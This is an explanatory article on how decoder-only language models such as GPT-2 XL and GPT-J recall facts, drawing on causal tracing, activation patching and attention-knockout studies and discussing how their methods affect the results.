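# How text-only language models recall facts: information flow and the layers involved

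## What happens inside a language model when it completes a factual sentence?

Factual recall is the process by which a language model completes a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the word "Apple". The prompt does not contain the answer, so the answer has to come from the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. It also has to reach the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, study this process mostly by altering a model's internal states and measuring how the answer changes.

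Two studies shaped research on this question. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the internal states that a factual answer depends on. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how information reaches the position where the model predicts the answer. The Beats Music prompt comes from their paper. Both studies used GPT-2 XL (released in 2019, 1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (2021, 6 billion parameters, 28 layers), which are old and small by the standards of 2026. These models are decoder-only transformers, networks that process text from left to right and predict one token at a time.

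### From tokens to probabilities

A fact of this kind has a subject (Beats Music), a relation (is owned by) and an attribute (Apple), which some papers call the object.

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 entries. Rare names break into several pieces: "Pietro Mennea" becomes Piet, ro, Men, nea. If we treat each word of the Beats Music prompt as one token for simplicity, the prompt has five positions. "Music" is the last subject token, and "by" is in the last position, from which the model predicts the answer.

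For each token the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers called the embedding. GPT-2 XL also adds a vector that encodes the token's place in the text. Every layer then updates the vector at every position by the same rule:

xᵢ(l) = xᵢ(l−1) + aᵢ(l) + mᵢ(l)

For the token at position i, the vector xᵢ(l) is the hidden state after layer l, aᵢ(l) is what the layer's attention sublayer adds, and mᵢ(l) is what its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) sublayer adds. Many papers call the MLP sublayer a feed-forward layer. After the last layer, the model takes the hidden state at "by" and multiplies it by an output matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. If the model recalls the fact correctly, "Apple" gets the highest probability.

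Layer numbers can differ between papers. Meng and colleagues number the layers of GPT-2 XL from 0 to 47, while Geva and colleagues number them from 1 to 48, so a given layer's number is one higher in Geva and colleagues' paper.

### The residual stream

Each layer updates the state only by adding to it. In GPT-2 XL, the final state at "by" is therefore the sum of 97 vectors: the embedding of "by", 48 attention outputs and 48 MLP outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as the channel through which layers communicate. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to all later layers, unless one of them adds a vector that cancels it.

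Elhage and colleagues developed this view using toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and said they had made much less progress in understanding MLPs. Researchers now also use the notation for full-sized models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), for example, describes the residual stream as the embeddings plus everything the components have added so far. Like most of the literature, it leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step, to keep the formulas short.

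Because the state is a sum, a researcher can delete one term, or replace it with its value from another run, and let the rest of the computation continue. But removing an early term also changes many later ones. For example, the attention output at layer 20 depends on what layers 1 to 19 added.

### What attention adds, and why the last subject token matters

An attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position i, a head gives every available position j a weight Aᵢⱼ. It computes the weights by comparing a vector derived from the state at i (the query) with vectors derived from the states at each j (the keys), and softmax makes them sum to one. The head then adds up the states from the previous layer in proportion to these weights, after multiplying them by a matrix W of its own:

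head output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · xⱼ(l−1) · W

Elhage and colleagues point out that the weights A determine which positions the information comes from, while the matrix W separately determines which part of the state moves and in what form it arrives.

Attention is the only part of the transformer that moves information between positions. The MLP applies the same function to each position's vector separately, and the additions in the update rule never mix positions. So "Music" can affect the prediction after "by" only if attention heads carry its information there, either directly or through "is" or "owned". Geva and colleagues' main method, attention knockout, relies on this. They block attention between chosen positions and measure how far the answer's probability falls.

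Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Before applying softmax, the model adds minus infinity to the score of every later position, which makes its weight exactly zero. This causal mask limits where the model can assemble a fact. In the name "Beats Music", the state at "Beats" depends on that word alone, which could also be a verb. "Music" is the first position whose state can depend on the whole name.

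The mask also means that each layer's hidden state at "Music" is the same whether the sentence continues with "is owned by" or "was founded in", because the relation comes later. If the model retrieves anything about Apple at that position, it does so without any information about which relation will follow. In a prompt that puts the relation first, such as "The owner of Beats Music is", the hidden states at "Music" can depend on the relation.

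This doesn't prove that the model uses the state at "Music", since "is", "owned" and "by" can also draw on the full name. Geva and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 XL by blocking attention from the last position to all but one of the subject's tokens. The probability of the answer typically dropped by 50% to 100% when the last subject token was among those blocked, but the model usually still made the same prediction when only that subject token was left open.

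The decisive token tends to be the last one in the subject, but there are exceptions. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which corrupts the subject with noise and then restores individual states to see which of them bring the answer back. They found that the decisive token for the maker of "Windows Media Player" is "Windows", and for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric" it is "Mitsubishi". In both names, an early word already suggests the answer.

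### The MLP as a key-value memory

An MLP sublayer consists of two matrices with a simple non-linear function f between them. One can write its output as a sum over its neurons:

m = Σₙ f(kₙ · z) vₙ

The input z is the state at that position after the attention sublayer has added its output. In GPT-J the two sublayers run in parallel, so the MLP uses the state before attention. Each neuron n has a row kₙ in the first matrix and a column vₙ in the second. The product kₙ · z measures how well the input matches the neuron's pattern, f suppresses poor matches, and the sublayer adds vₙ to the residual stream in proportion to the output of f. The number of neurons is typically four times the length of the hidden state.

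Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the rows as keys and the columns as values, much as in a lookup table. The formula is the same as that of an older design called a neural memory, except that the match scores in a transformer do not have to sum to one. The paper's contribution was to check what the keys and values contain in a trained model, a 16-layer next-token predictor trained on Wikipedia text (Meng and colleagues wrongly describe it as a masked model).

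To study the keys, the researchers sampled 160 neurons, ten per layer, and retrieved the 25 text fragments from the training data that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered between 65% and 80% of the fragments. In layers 1 to 9 of 16, the patterns were mostly superficial, often a shared last word such as "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, they more often involved meaning. One neuron in layer 13 responded to fragments that end in a time range, and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

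The evidence on the values is weaker. The researchers multiplied each value vector by the model's output matrix to find the token with the highest score, then checked whether that token matched the word following the text fragment that most activated the same neuron. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11, the match rate climbed to about 3.5%, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still low. Lower layers may encode information in a different form that the output matrix cannot decode.

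Single neurons usually don't determine a prediction either. Between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer were active on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked token differed from that of every individual neuron. When a neuron's top-ranked token matched the layer's, it was often a common word like "the" or "of". An MLP layer's output is therefore mostly a blend of many small contributions, and the data don't support describing the layer as a lookup table with one fact per row. The tests also used ordinary text, not statements about named entities.

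Geva and colleagues (2023) later applied the same reading to factual prompts. They took the neurons that contributed most to the state at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL and inspected the tokens that their value vectors promote. For the subject Beats Music, one such neuron, in layer 20 of 48, promotes "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS". This example shows how an MLP could supply a fact, but the researchers found it by manual inspection and left the question of how common such neurons are to future work.

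Meng and colleagues use the memory idea more loosely. They treat the joint activation of all the neurons in a sublayer as the key and the sublayer's whole output as the value, so a fact need not belong to any one neuron. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the neuron-level formulation to describe the feed-forward layer.

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, a philosophical paper without experiments of its own, describes an idealised case of factual recall. In "Michael Jordan plays", an attention head brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The first MLP matrix detects the combination, the second adds associated facts such as playing basketball, and another attention head moves these to the last position. Beckmann also points out that any matrix multiplication can be described either as weights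 detecting patterns in the input or as the input retrieving stored vectors. The arithmetic is identical, so showing that an MLP is literally a memory that stores facts requires evidence about what particular weights do in a trained model, not just the formula.

### The usual test material

Most of the experiments take their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test whether one can overwrite a fact in a model. Each of its 21,919 records has a subject, a relation and a true attribute. The records cover 20,391 subjects but only about 34 relations. The prompts come from templates, so "{} plays the sport of" yields a prompt for any athlete. Each record also has a false attribute for the overwriting tests, which gives the dataset its name, but studies of recall need only the true one.

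These studies also exclude every fact that the model fails to produce. Meng and colleagues let GPT-2 XL continue the templates, always taking the most probable token, and kept a text if the correct attribute appeared before any other capitalised word. They used the text before the attribute as the prompt, and sampled 1,000 of these prompts. The correct token had an average probability of only 27.0%, so a "known" fact in this literature is one where the correct token was the most probable, often with a low probability. Geva and colleagues (2023) followed the same procedure and obtained 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. They scored only the next token, which may be just the start of the attribute, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

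The filter makes sense, since one cannot trace the recall of a fact that the model does not recall. But it excludes wrong answers, so the results cannot show how recall fails. It also excludes facts that the model would produce under a different wording. The excluded share may be large, since on another question set, zsRE, the unmodified GPT-2 XL got only 24.2% of a set of control facts right.

Some answers that pass the filter may not be recall in any strong sense. Meng and colleagues found that when GPT-2 XL names the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive word is "Madame", which looks more like a good guess from a French title than knowledge of her life. Comparing models is also difficult, because researchers must either give each model its own set of facts or, as Meng and colleagues did when they moved on to GPT-J, test the larger model on the facts that the smaller one could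 answer. Scoring a single token also reveals little about how a model produces the rest of a long name. The 2022 study did not cover logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

### Storage, presence and movement

"Where is the fact?" sounds like one question, but it runs together three that call for different experiments.

Storage concerns the weights. Some set of these numbers links Beats Music to Apple, and they stay the same whatever prompt the model is completing. Presence concerns the hidden states during a particular run, specifically at which positions and after which layers they contain information about Apple. Movement concerns the layers in which attention takes that information from one position to another. Beckmann compares storage and presence to a distinction in the philosophy of mind between beliefs a person holds all the time and beliefs that are active at a given moment.

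The answers can differ. Attention copies information without removing it from its source, so the same fact may be present at both "Music" and "by". A state may also contain information that no later layer uses. A head's matrix W can also transform the information it copies. If the state at "Music" only identified the company, a head could convert that into "Apple" on the way to the last position. The fact would then be stored in the head's weights, and "Apple" would never have been present at "Music".

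Geva and colleagues (2023) distinguish causal tracing, which tests whether information is present, from attention knockout, which tests whether it moves. Neither method changes any weights, so Meng and colleagues followed their tracing with a separate experiment on storage. The value vector of the neuron in layer 20 is a plausible place for part of the link between Beats Music and Apple, and the neuron's activity at "Music" suggests that the information is present there from that layer on. We can't determine from this neuron whether the information ever reaches "by", or in which layers.

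## Which internal states carry the fact?

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing in 2022 to find out which hidden states a factual answer depends on. The method adapts causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is the subject's name, the effect is the answer's probability, and every hidden state is a possible intermediate.

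### How causal tracing works

The method compares three runs of the model on the same prompt.

In the clean run, the model processes the intact prompt and the researchers save every hidden state. "The Space Needle is in the city of" has nine tokens, because "Needle" splits into "Need" and "le". The 48 layers of GPT-2 XL therefore produce 432 hidden states to test.

In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of all the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings, which is usually enough to stop the model from predicting the correct answer. The other words keep their original embeddings, but the states at the words after the subject still change because attention brings in information from the noisy subject tokens.

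The third run starts with the same noise, but at one chosen layer and position, the researchers replace the hidden state with the one saved from the clean run. All later layers compute as usual. The researchers repeat this for every state in the grid, using ten samples of noise per prompt.

Two differences in the probability p of the correct answer summarise the result:

total effect = p(clean) − p(corrupted)

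indirect effect = p(restored) − p(corrupted)

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the indirect effect is how much of that loss is recovered by restoring one clean state. For the Space Needle prompt, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives a probability for "Seattle" of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922. Suppose that restoring the state at "le" in some middle layer raises the probability to 0.462, a number invented for this example. The indirect effect of that state is then 0.462 − 0.001 = 0.461.

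Hase and colleagues also divide the indirect effect by the total effect. The resulting fraction is 0 if the restored state changes nothing and 1 if it brings back the original probability. In the example it is 0.461 / 0.922 = 0.5. The fraction makes facts comparable even when the model is more confident about some than others. A model might give another answer a probability of only 0.30, which noise lowers to 0.10 and a restored state raises to 0.20. The absolute effect is then 0.10, but the fraction is again 0.5. Meng and colleagues average the absolute effects, so facts the model is confident about have more influence on their results.

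### What the traces of GPT-2 XL look like

Meng and colleagues traced their sample of 1,000 known facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the average probability of the correct token from 27.0% to 8.5%. They report this drop, the average total effect, as 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring single states had a strong effect in two regions of the grid. One, the late site, is at the last position in the final layers. An effect is expected there because the model computes its prediction from the final layer's state at that position, so restoring that state brings back the clean output exactly. The other region, the early site, is at the last subject token in the middle layers. The strongest average effect there came from restoring the state after layer 15 of 48 (counting from 0), which brought back 8.7 points, a little under half of the total effect. The exact size is uncertain because the paper's appendix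 gives the restored probability at this layer as 15.0%, which would make the effect only about 6.5 points.

The most effective layer also varies between facts. Choosing the best layer at the last subject token separately for each fact gave an average restored probability of 19.5%. Some of this gain over using one layer for all facts is due to noise, since taking the maximum for each fact favors layers that scored high by chance. But Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and also found many whose strongest effects were well outside the middle of the average curve, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20 of 28.

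The state after layer 15 contains everything that the first 16 layers have added at that position. To separate the contributions, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP and attention sublayers instead of whole states. Restoring a single sublayer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs had the largest effect, 6.6 points, when the window was centred on layer 17 of 48. Restoring attention outputs at that token had an effect of at most 1.6 points. Attention mattered more at the last position, where restoring its outputs around layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5%, an effect of about 8 points.

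Meng and colleagues tested whether the last subject token stands out only because it is the last token that receives noise. When they added noise to the following token as well, the effects became somewhat weaker, but the last subject token still stood out. They found a similar pattern in GPT-J (28 layers) and GPT-NeoX (2022, 20 billion parameters, 44 layers), although attention in the first layers played a larger role at the last subject token in those models.

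### Freezing the MLPs

These results don't explain why a clean state in a low layer helps. The state could already contain the answer, or it could just identify the subject, with later layers producing the answer.

Meng and colleagues distinguished these possibilities with a modified restoration run. They restored a clean state at the last subject token but held the later MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run, so those MLPs could not respond to the clean state. If restoring the state still helped the model recover the correct answer, the state's information must have reached the answer without them.

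States in the lowest layers lost their effect under this restriction, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. When the researchers froze the attention outputs instead, they saw no such difference between low and high layers. In the Space Needle example, a low-layer state at "le" would help the model only if the MLPs in the following layers process it. A higher-layer state already contains the results of that processing, so it can lead to "Seattle" without those MLPs.

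The experiment therefore adds an order of events to the traces, but it has two weaknesses. Restoring a low layer leaves more MLPs to freeze than restoring a high one, so we should expect some loss of effect. The model also computed the frozen outputs from a noisy name, so they may counteract the restored state. The comparison with attention partly addresses these weaknesses, because the researchers froze the attention outputs in the same way and the same layers.

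### The hypothesis

Meng and colleagues proposed from these results that factual recall takes place in the MLP sublayers of a range of middle layers, at the last subject token. Each MLP in that range receives a vector that encodes the subject, and it outputs properties of the subject that the model memorised in training. The outputs add up from layer to layer, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the last position.

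They also suggested that no layer in the range has a special role, and that the model could have stored any given fact equally well in any of the middle MLPs. They based this on a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues, who found that exchanging transformer layers changes behaviour little. But Hase and colleagues cite other work in which swapping layers arbitrarily did great damage. If later layers need particular input from earlier ones, it should matter where a fact enters the residual stream, so this part of the hypothesis is more doubtful than the rest.

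Meng and colleagues tested the part of the hypothesis about weights by rewriting facts in a single MLP with an editing method called ROME. Hase and colleagues note that attention layers can also show large tracing effects, and that editing experiments were needed to establish that MLP weights are better to edit than attention weights. The tracing evidence also depends on several choices in the method, which other researchers have since varied.

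### Restoring several layers at once

The MLP peak at layer 17 comes from restoring layers 13 to 22 together, so it can't show which of those ten layers matter. Even if only one layer mattered, all ten windows that include it would show an effect, and the curve would still have a broad peak.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored MLP outputs at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL, either one layer at a time or in windows of neighbouring layers. If each layer contributed independently, the effect of restoring a window would equal the sum of its single-layer effects. But the peak effect of restoring a window was 1.40 times the peak of the summed effects for three layers, 1.75 times for five, and 1.59 times for ten. The single-layer effects had only a weak peak, at layer 15 of 48.

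Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons for the difference. Restoring adjacent layers together may stop corrupted information from passing through the layers in between. The layers may also carry out a step together that none of them can carry out alone. The second explanation fits Meng and colleagues' hypothesis that information accumulates over many layers. Either way, the height of the peak measures the effect of the whole window and cannot be divided among its layers. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the individual effects are small, as they were for Meng and colleagues.

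### Noise or another subject

Instead of adding noise, a researcher can corrupt the prompt by replacing the subject with a different real one. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining interpretability methods to non-experts, presents activation patching in this form. The researcher first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its internal states. In a second run, on "The Colosseum is in", the researcher inserts one saved state and checks whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

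For factual recall, the choice between adding noise and replacing the subject makes a large difference. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts with different answers but the same number of tokens, so that the positions line up. They traced GPT-2 XL with each method, restoring five MLP outputs at a time at the last subject token. They found a clear peak around layer 16 of 48 with noise, but it was barely visible with replaced subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

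One possible reason is that noise produces embeddings unlike any that occurred in training, which may disrupt the model more generally. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this on another task, in which GPT-2 small (2019, 12 layers) completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the name to the end of the sentence. In clean runs, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", making "John" the right answer, the heads attended to "John" in the same way. When the researchers instead added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the clean outputs of the heads that normally guide them repaired the answer fully after the replacement but only about halfway after noise.

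Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it comes from a task that doesn't involve recalling facts. They don't claim that the peak found with noise is an illusion. On simple arithmetic in GPT-J, they found the opposite, with replacement giving peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did.

The two kinds of corruption may also measure different things. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a patching experiment finds only the states that differ between the two prompts. "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" are both English statements about a landmark's location, so exchanging states between them traces only which landmark it is. To trace the choice of attribute, one could compare "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of". Strong noise may remove all of this information about the subject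 at once. Some of the larger peak could therefore come from MLPs that help the model recognise the subject as a landmark, or even as a place, and a comparison with the Louvre would miss their contribution.

The amount of noise also matters. When Meng and colleagues used noise with the same standard deviation as the embeddings, instead of three times that, the total effect became too small to trace anything. They describe their results as robust because other distributions of strong noise gave similar patterns. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with only slightly less noise than in the 2022 study, the model can still produce the correct answer. Like Zhang and Nanda, they recommend replacing the subject where possible instead of adding noise. Zhang and Nanda would use noise only when no suitable replacement has the same number of tokens.

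### Probability or logit difference

The results also depend on how one measures the answer. Meng and colleagues used the probability of the correct token. Another measure is the logit difference, which is the correct token's score before softmax minus the score of a particular wrong token, such as "Paris" minus "Rome".

Softmax is exponential, so the same increase in score can change the probability by very different amounts. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4. This raises a probability of 1% to about 7%, but one of 30% to about 76%. If several states each add a similar amount to the score, the one that acts where the probability rises steeply will look far more important than the others.

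This affects the claim about the last subject token. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every position in GPT-2 XL, added up the effects over all layers, and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

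With noise as the corruption method and logit difference as the metric, the middle tokens of the subject's name had a larger total effect than the last token. So the last token stands out partly because of the metric. The contrast between it and the rest of the name is weaker than Meng and colleagues' figures suggest, although three of the four ratios still favour the last token.

Probability can also hide states that work against the correct answer. In the corrupted Space Needle run, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.001, so restoring a harmful state could lower it by at most 0.001. The logit difference has no such floor, but it can rise when a patch merely damages the model. After a replacement, the model strongly favours the wrong answer, so the damage lowers that answer's score and increases the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most but advise checking several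 metrics, as well as the scores of the individual answers.

### Sufficient or necessary

Causal tracing shows whether a clean state is enough to bring the answer back when the model's information about the subject is corrupted. It doesn't show whether that state is necessary. Testing that requires putting a corrupted state into a clean run and checking whether the answer disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first a test of sufficiency and the second a test of necessity, and stress that the results can differ.

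Suppose two MLP layers can each supply "Seattle" on their own. Restoring either one brings back the answer, so both look important in a causal trace. Corrupting only one doesn't change the answer, because the other still supplies it, so neither looks necessary. If the model needs both layers together, restoring only one doesn't bring back the answer, and corrupting either one loses it.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the second case with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Corrupting both words and restoring only the head's output doesn't bring the answer back, because the neuron's input still lacks "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output does, because its clean value already reflects all the earlier steps. A test of sufficiency would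 therefore find only the neuron, although the circuit also needs the head.

The same could happen in factual recall. At "le", attention has to bring in "Space" and "Need" before an MLP can recognise the Space Needle. In the corrupted run, the embedding of "le" is also noisy, so restoring attention outputs there may not be enough to rebuild the name. The 1.6 points that Meng and colleagues measured for attention at the last subject token are therefore weak evidence that attention plays only a small part there. Their larger figure for MLPs is more reliable, but it shows only that restoring MLP outputs is enough to partly recover the answer when the relation's words are intact.

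Tests of necessity can also be biased, making a component look less important than it is in normal operation. This happens because later components sometimes partly compensate when it is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which this compensation made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

### Swapping an output or deleting it

When researchers remove a component's output, they have to decide what to put in its place. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) compares two options in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, each with an attention and an MLP sublayer. For each of the 24 sublayers, Guo, Du and Chen either set the output at the last position to zero or replaced it with the same sublayer's output from another prompt. They call the method Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition, after a statistical technique that divides the variation in a result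 among its causes.

They took the replacement from a donor prompt, chosen from the ten most similar to the original. Similar here means that the model favours the correct answer by a similar margin and that its layers contribute to the answer by similar amounts. Using 500 pairs of CounterFact prompts, they calculated a score for each sublayer:

score = average of (Y − Y′)² / (2 · variance of Y)

Y is the logit difference between the correct answer and a wrong one in the clean run, and Y′ is that difference after the change. A high score means the change disturbs the answer a lot. If swapping gives a higher score than deleting, the wrong content does more harm than no content, and they conclude that the sublayer carries content specific to the prompt. If deleting does more harm, the model needs some output from the sublayer but depends less on which prompt it comes from.

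The first MLP ranks highest of the 24 sublayers by Guo and colleagues' swap score, but much lower by three common measures. It ranks ninth by the effect of deleting it, 11th by direct logit attribution, which measures how far a sublayer's output directly raises the answer's score, and 13th by AtP*, a fast gradient-based approximation of patching. Swapping the first MLP's output disturbed the answer 2.31 times as much as deleting it. In one example, the model correctly completed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When the researchers replaced the first MLP's output with its output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell from first to 95th place.

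To find out what kind of content the sublayers carry, Guo and colleagues controlled what the two prompts had in common. Some donor prompts had the same subject but a different relation, some had the same relation but a different subject, and some shared neither. They used 141 pairs of each kind. If a sublayer carries information about the relation, a donor with the same relation should do little harm. The swap scores were:

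| What differs in the donor prompt | First MLP (layer 0 of 12) | Attention in layer 9 of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| Relation only | 0.172 | 0.014 |
| Subject only | 0.081 | almost unchanged |

For the first MLP, keeping the relation the same removed most of the disturbance, while keeping the subject the same removed little. For attention in layer 9, the disturbance depended mainly on whether the subject stayed the same. This suggests that, at the last position, the first MLP carries mainly information about the relation and the late attention sublayer brings in information about the subject.

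The result about the first MLP may largely reflect the prompt's final word. At the last position, this MLP receives that word's embedding plus the output of a single attention sublayer. In the Yahoo example, swapping the MLP's output largely replaces the model's early processing of "by" with its processing of "in". Prompts with the same relation often end in the same word, so a swap between them changes less. Zhang and Nanda also note that the first MLP strongly influences GPT-2's output whatever the task, so they disregard the first three layers in their plots.

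Guo and colleagues partly answer this, because the first MLP behaved differently across tasks. On the sentences about John and Mary, deleting its output did more harm than swapping it. But those sentences all end in "to", so a swap leaves the last word unchanged, and the comparison can't rule out the simpler explanation. They also tested whether the effect of a swap just stays in the residual stream until the end. When they held the late attention and MLP outputs at their clean values, 82% of the disturbance disappeared, so later layers process what the first MLP adds. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first attention sublayer ranked highest instead.

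This ranking is compatible with the causal traces because Guo and colleagues changed outputs only at the last position, while the early site that Meng and colleagues found is at the last subject token. The first MLP can determine what kind of answer the model gives by processing "is in the city of", without holding any information about the Space Needle.

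## When do the subject and the relation reach the last position?

Causal tracing showed that the last subject token carries information about the subject in the middle layers. The model makes its prediction at the last position, so attention has to move that information there, along with information about the relation. In 2023, Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout to find the layers where this happens.

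### How attention knockout works

The method extends the causal mask, which already blocks attention to later positions. To cut the connection from "Music" to "by", Geva and colleagues also set the mask entry for that pair to minus infinity, so softmax gives "Music" a weight of exactly zero. They do this in every head of the chosen layers and leave all other connections open. Researchers still use this definition, for example in *Back to the Question* (2026), a study of models that also take images.

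Geva and colleagues block several neighbouring layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and five in GPT-J (28 layers), which is a little under a fifth of each model. They slide this window through the model and measure how the probability p of the answer changes at each step:

relative change = (p(blocked) − p(clean)) / p(clean)

If blocking lowers the probability of "Apple" from 0.30 to 0.12, the relative change is −60%. "Apple" could still be the most probable token if every other token is below 0.12, so this change doesn't mean that the model gets 60% of its answers wrong.

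### Where the blocked attention goes

The weights of a head always sum to one, so blocking some tokens raises the weights of the others. Suppose that one head at "by" distributes its attention as in the second column of this table (the numbers are invented):

| Token | Normal weight | Subject blocked | Subject's values set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Music | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
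| is | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| owned | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| by | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Without the subject, the other three tokens have a total weight of 0.40. Softmax rescales them to sum to one, which amounts to dividing each by 0.40. "Owned" goes from 0.20 to 0.50, so the head now brings in two and a half times as much from it. The effect is larger for heads that concentrate on the subject. If a head normally gives the subject 0.95 of its attention, blocking the subject multiplies the other weights by 20.

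The probability of "Apple" could therefore fall either because the last position lacks information about Beats Music or because it has received an unusual amount of other information.

The last column shows an alternative called Value Zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023). It leaves the attention weights unchanged and zeroes the vectors that the head would copy from the chosen tokens. "Beats" and "Music" keep their weights of 0.30 but contribute nothing, and the other tokens' contributions don't change. Geva and colleagues describe this as effectively the same as their own method, but the table shows that the two match only for the blocked tokens. Value Zeroing has its own side effect, because the weights of the tokens that still contribute add up to only 0.40. Mohebbi and colleagues tested it on grammatical agreement in models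 that fill in a masked word, so their results don't show how much the difference between the methods matters for factual recall.

*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), which adapts knockout to a different architecture, acknowledges that the intervention puts a model in a condition that doesn't occur naturally. But it also gives a reason to think the missing information causes the drop in probability. The probability falls only when the block covers particular connections and layers, whereas we would expect a more even effect across them if the disturbance itself were responsible.

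### The results for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

Geva and colleagues applied knockout to the roughly 1,200 prompts they had collected for each model. They blocked attention from the last position either to the subject's tokens or to all other earlier tokens, which they treat as expressing the relation. In the Beats Music prompt, these other tokens are "is" and "owned".

Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. They concluded that the last position receives information about the relation before information about the subject.

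In the example, the last position, "by", would first receive information about the relation, ownership, and later receive information from "Music". This order matters for explaining recall because the last position could use the information about the relation to select the right information about the subject.

Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers and found the same order in both models, except that blocking the relation's tokens in a single layer of GPT-2 XL had no noticeable effect. They suggest that the model processes the relation over several layers, so no single layer is critical. Larger windows produced larger drops, as expected when more attention is blocked, but they also make the timing less precise, since a window of 21 layers covers almost half of GPT-2 XL.

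The 35% to 45% probably understates the relation's contribution, because the last token, "by", is part of the relation and its content is at the last position from the start. Geva and colleagues also blocked the last position's attention to itself, but this can't remove what is already in the residual stream there.

### Word order and the first token

In prompts like "Beats Music is owned by", the subject comes before the relation, so the order of the two effects might depend on word order. Geva and colleagues tested this by separating prompts that begin with the subject from those where it comes later, as in "The headquarter of WWE is in". Information about the subject reached the last position in the same range of layers in both groups. But when the relation came first, blocking its tokens had a larger effect, which extended over all layers.

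They attribute this difference to the first token of the prompt. Blocking attention to this token usually lowers the answer's probability substantially, whatever the token is. A plausible reason is that attention heads with nothing to retrieve put their weight on an uninformative token. Blocking attention to that token would force the weight onto tokens with content, as in the worked example.

The first token belongs to the subject in some prompts and to the relation in others, so blocking it can inflate either effect. Geva and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without blocking the first token. Blocking the rest of the subject lowered the probability by at most 40%, compared with 60% before. In GPT-J, blocking the relation's tokens around layers 5 to 20 of 28 lowered it by less than 5%, compared with about 20% throughout that range before. Both models still had distinct peaks for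 the relation and the subject. The order of arrival is therefore better supported than the size of the drops, and 40% is the safer figure for the subject.

They also checked the order using gradient-times-input, a method that blocks nothing. It measures how sensitive the answer's score is to a small change in each hidden state, then multiplies this by the state itself to estimate how much the state contributes. For the Beats Music prompt, "owned" contributed mainly in the first few layers, after which the last position appeared to have absorbed its information. Averaged over the prompts, the subject's tokens remained relevant until about two thirds of the way through the model, or roughly layer 32 of 48 in GPT-2 XL and layer 19 of 28 in GPT-J. Gradients only approximate the effect of removing a state. But this method doesn't redistribute attention, so its agreement with knockout makes it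 less likely that the order is a side effect of blocking.

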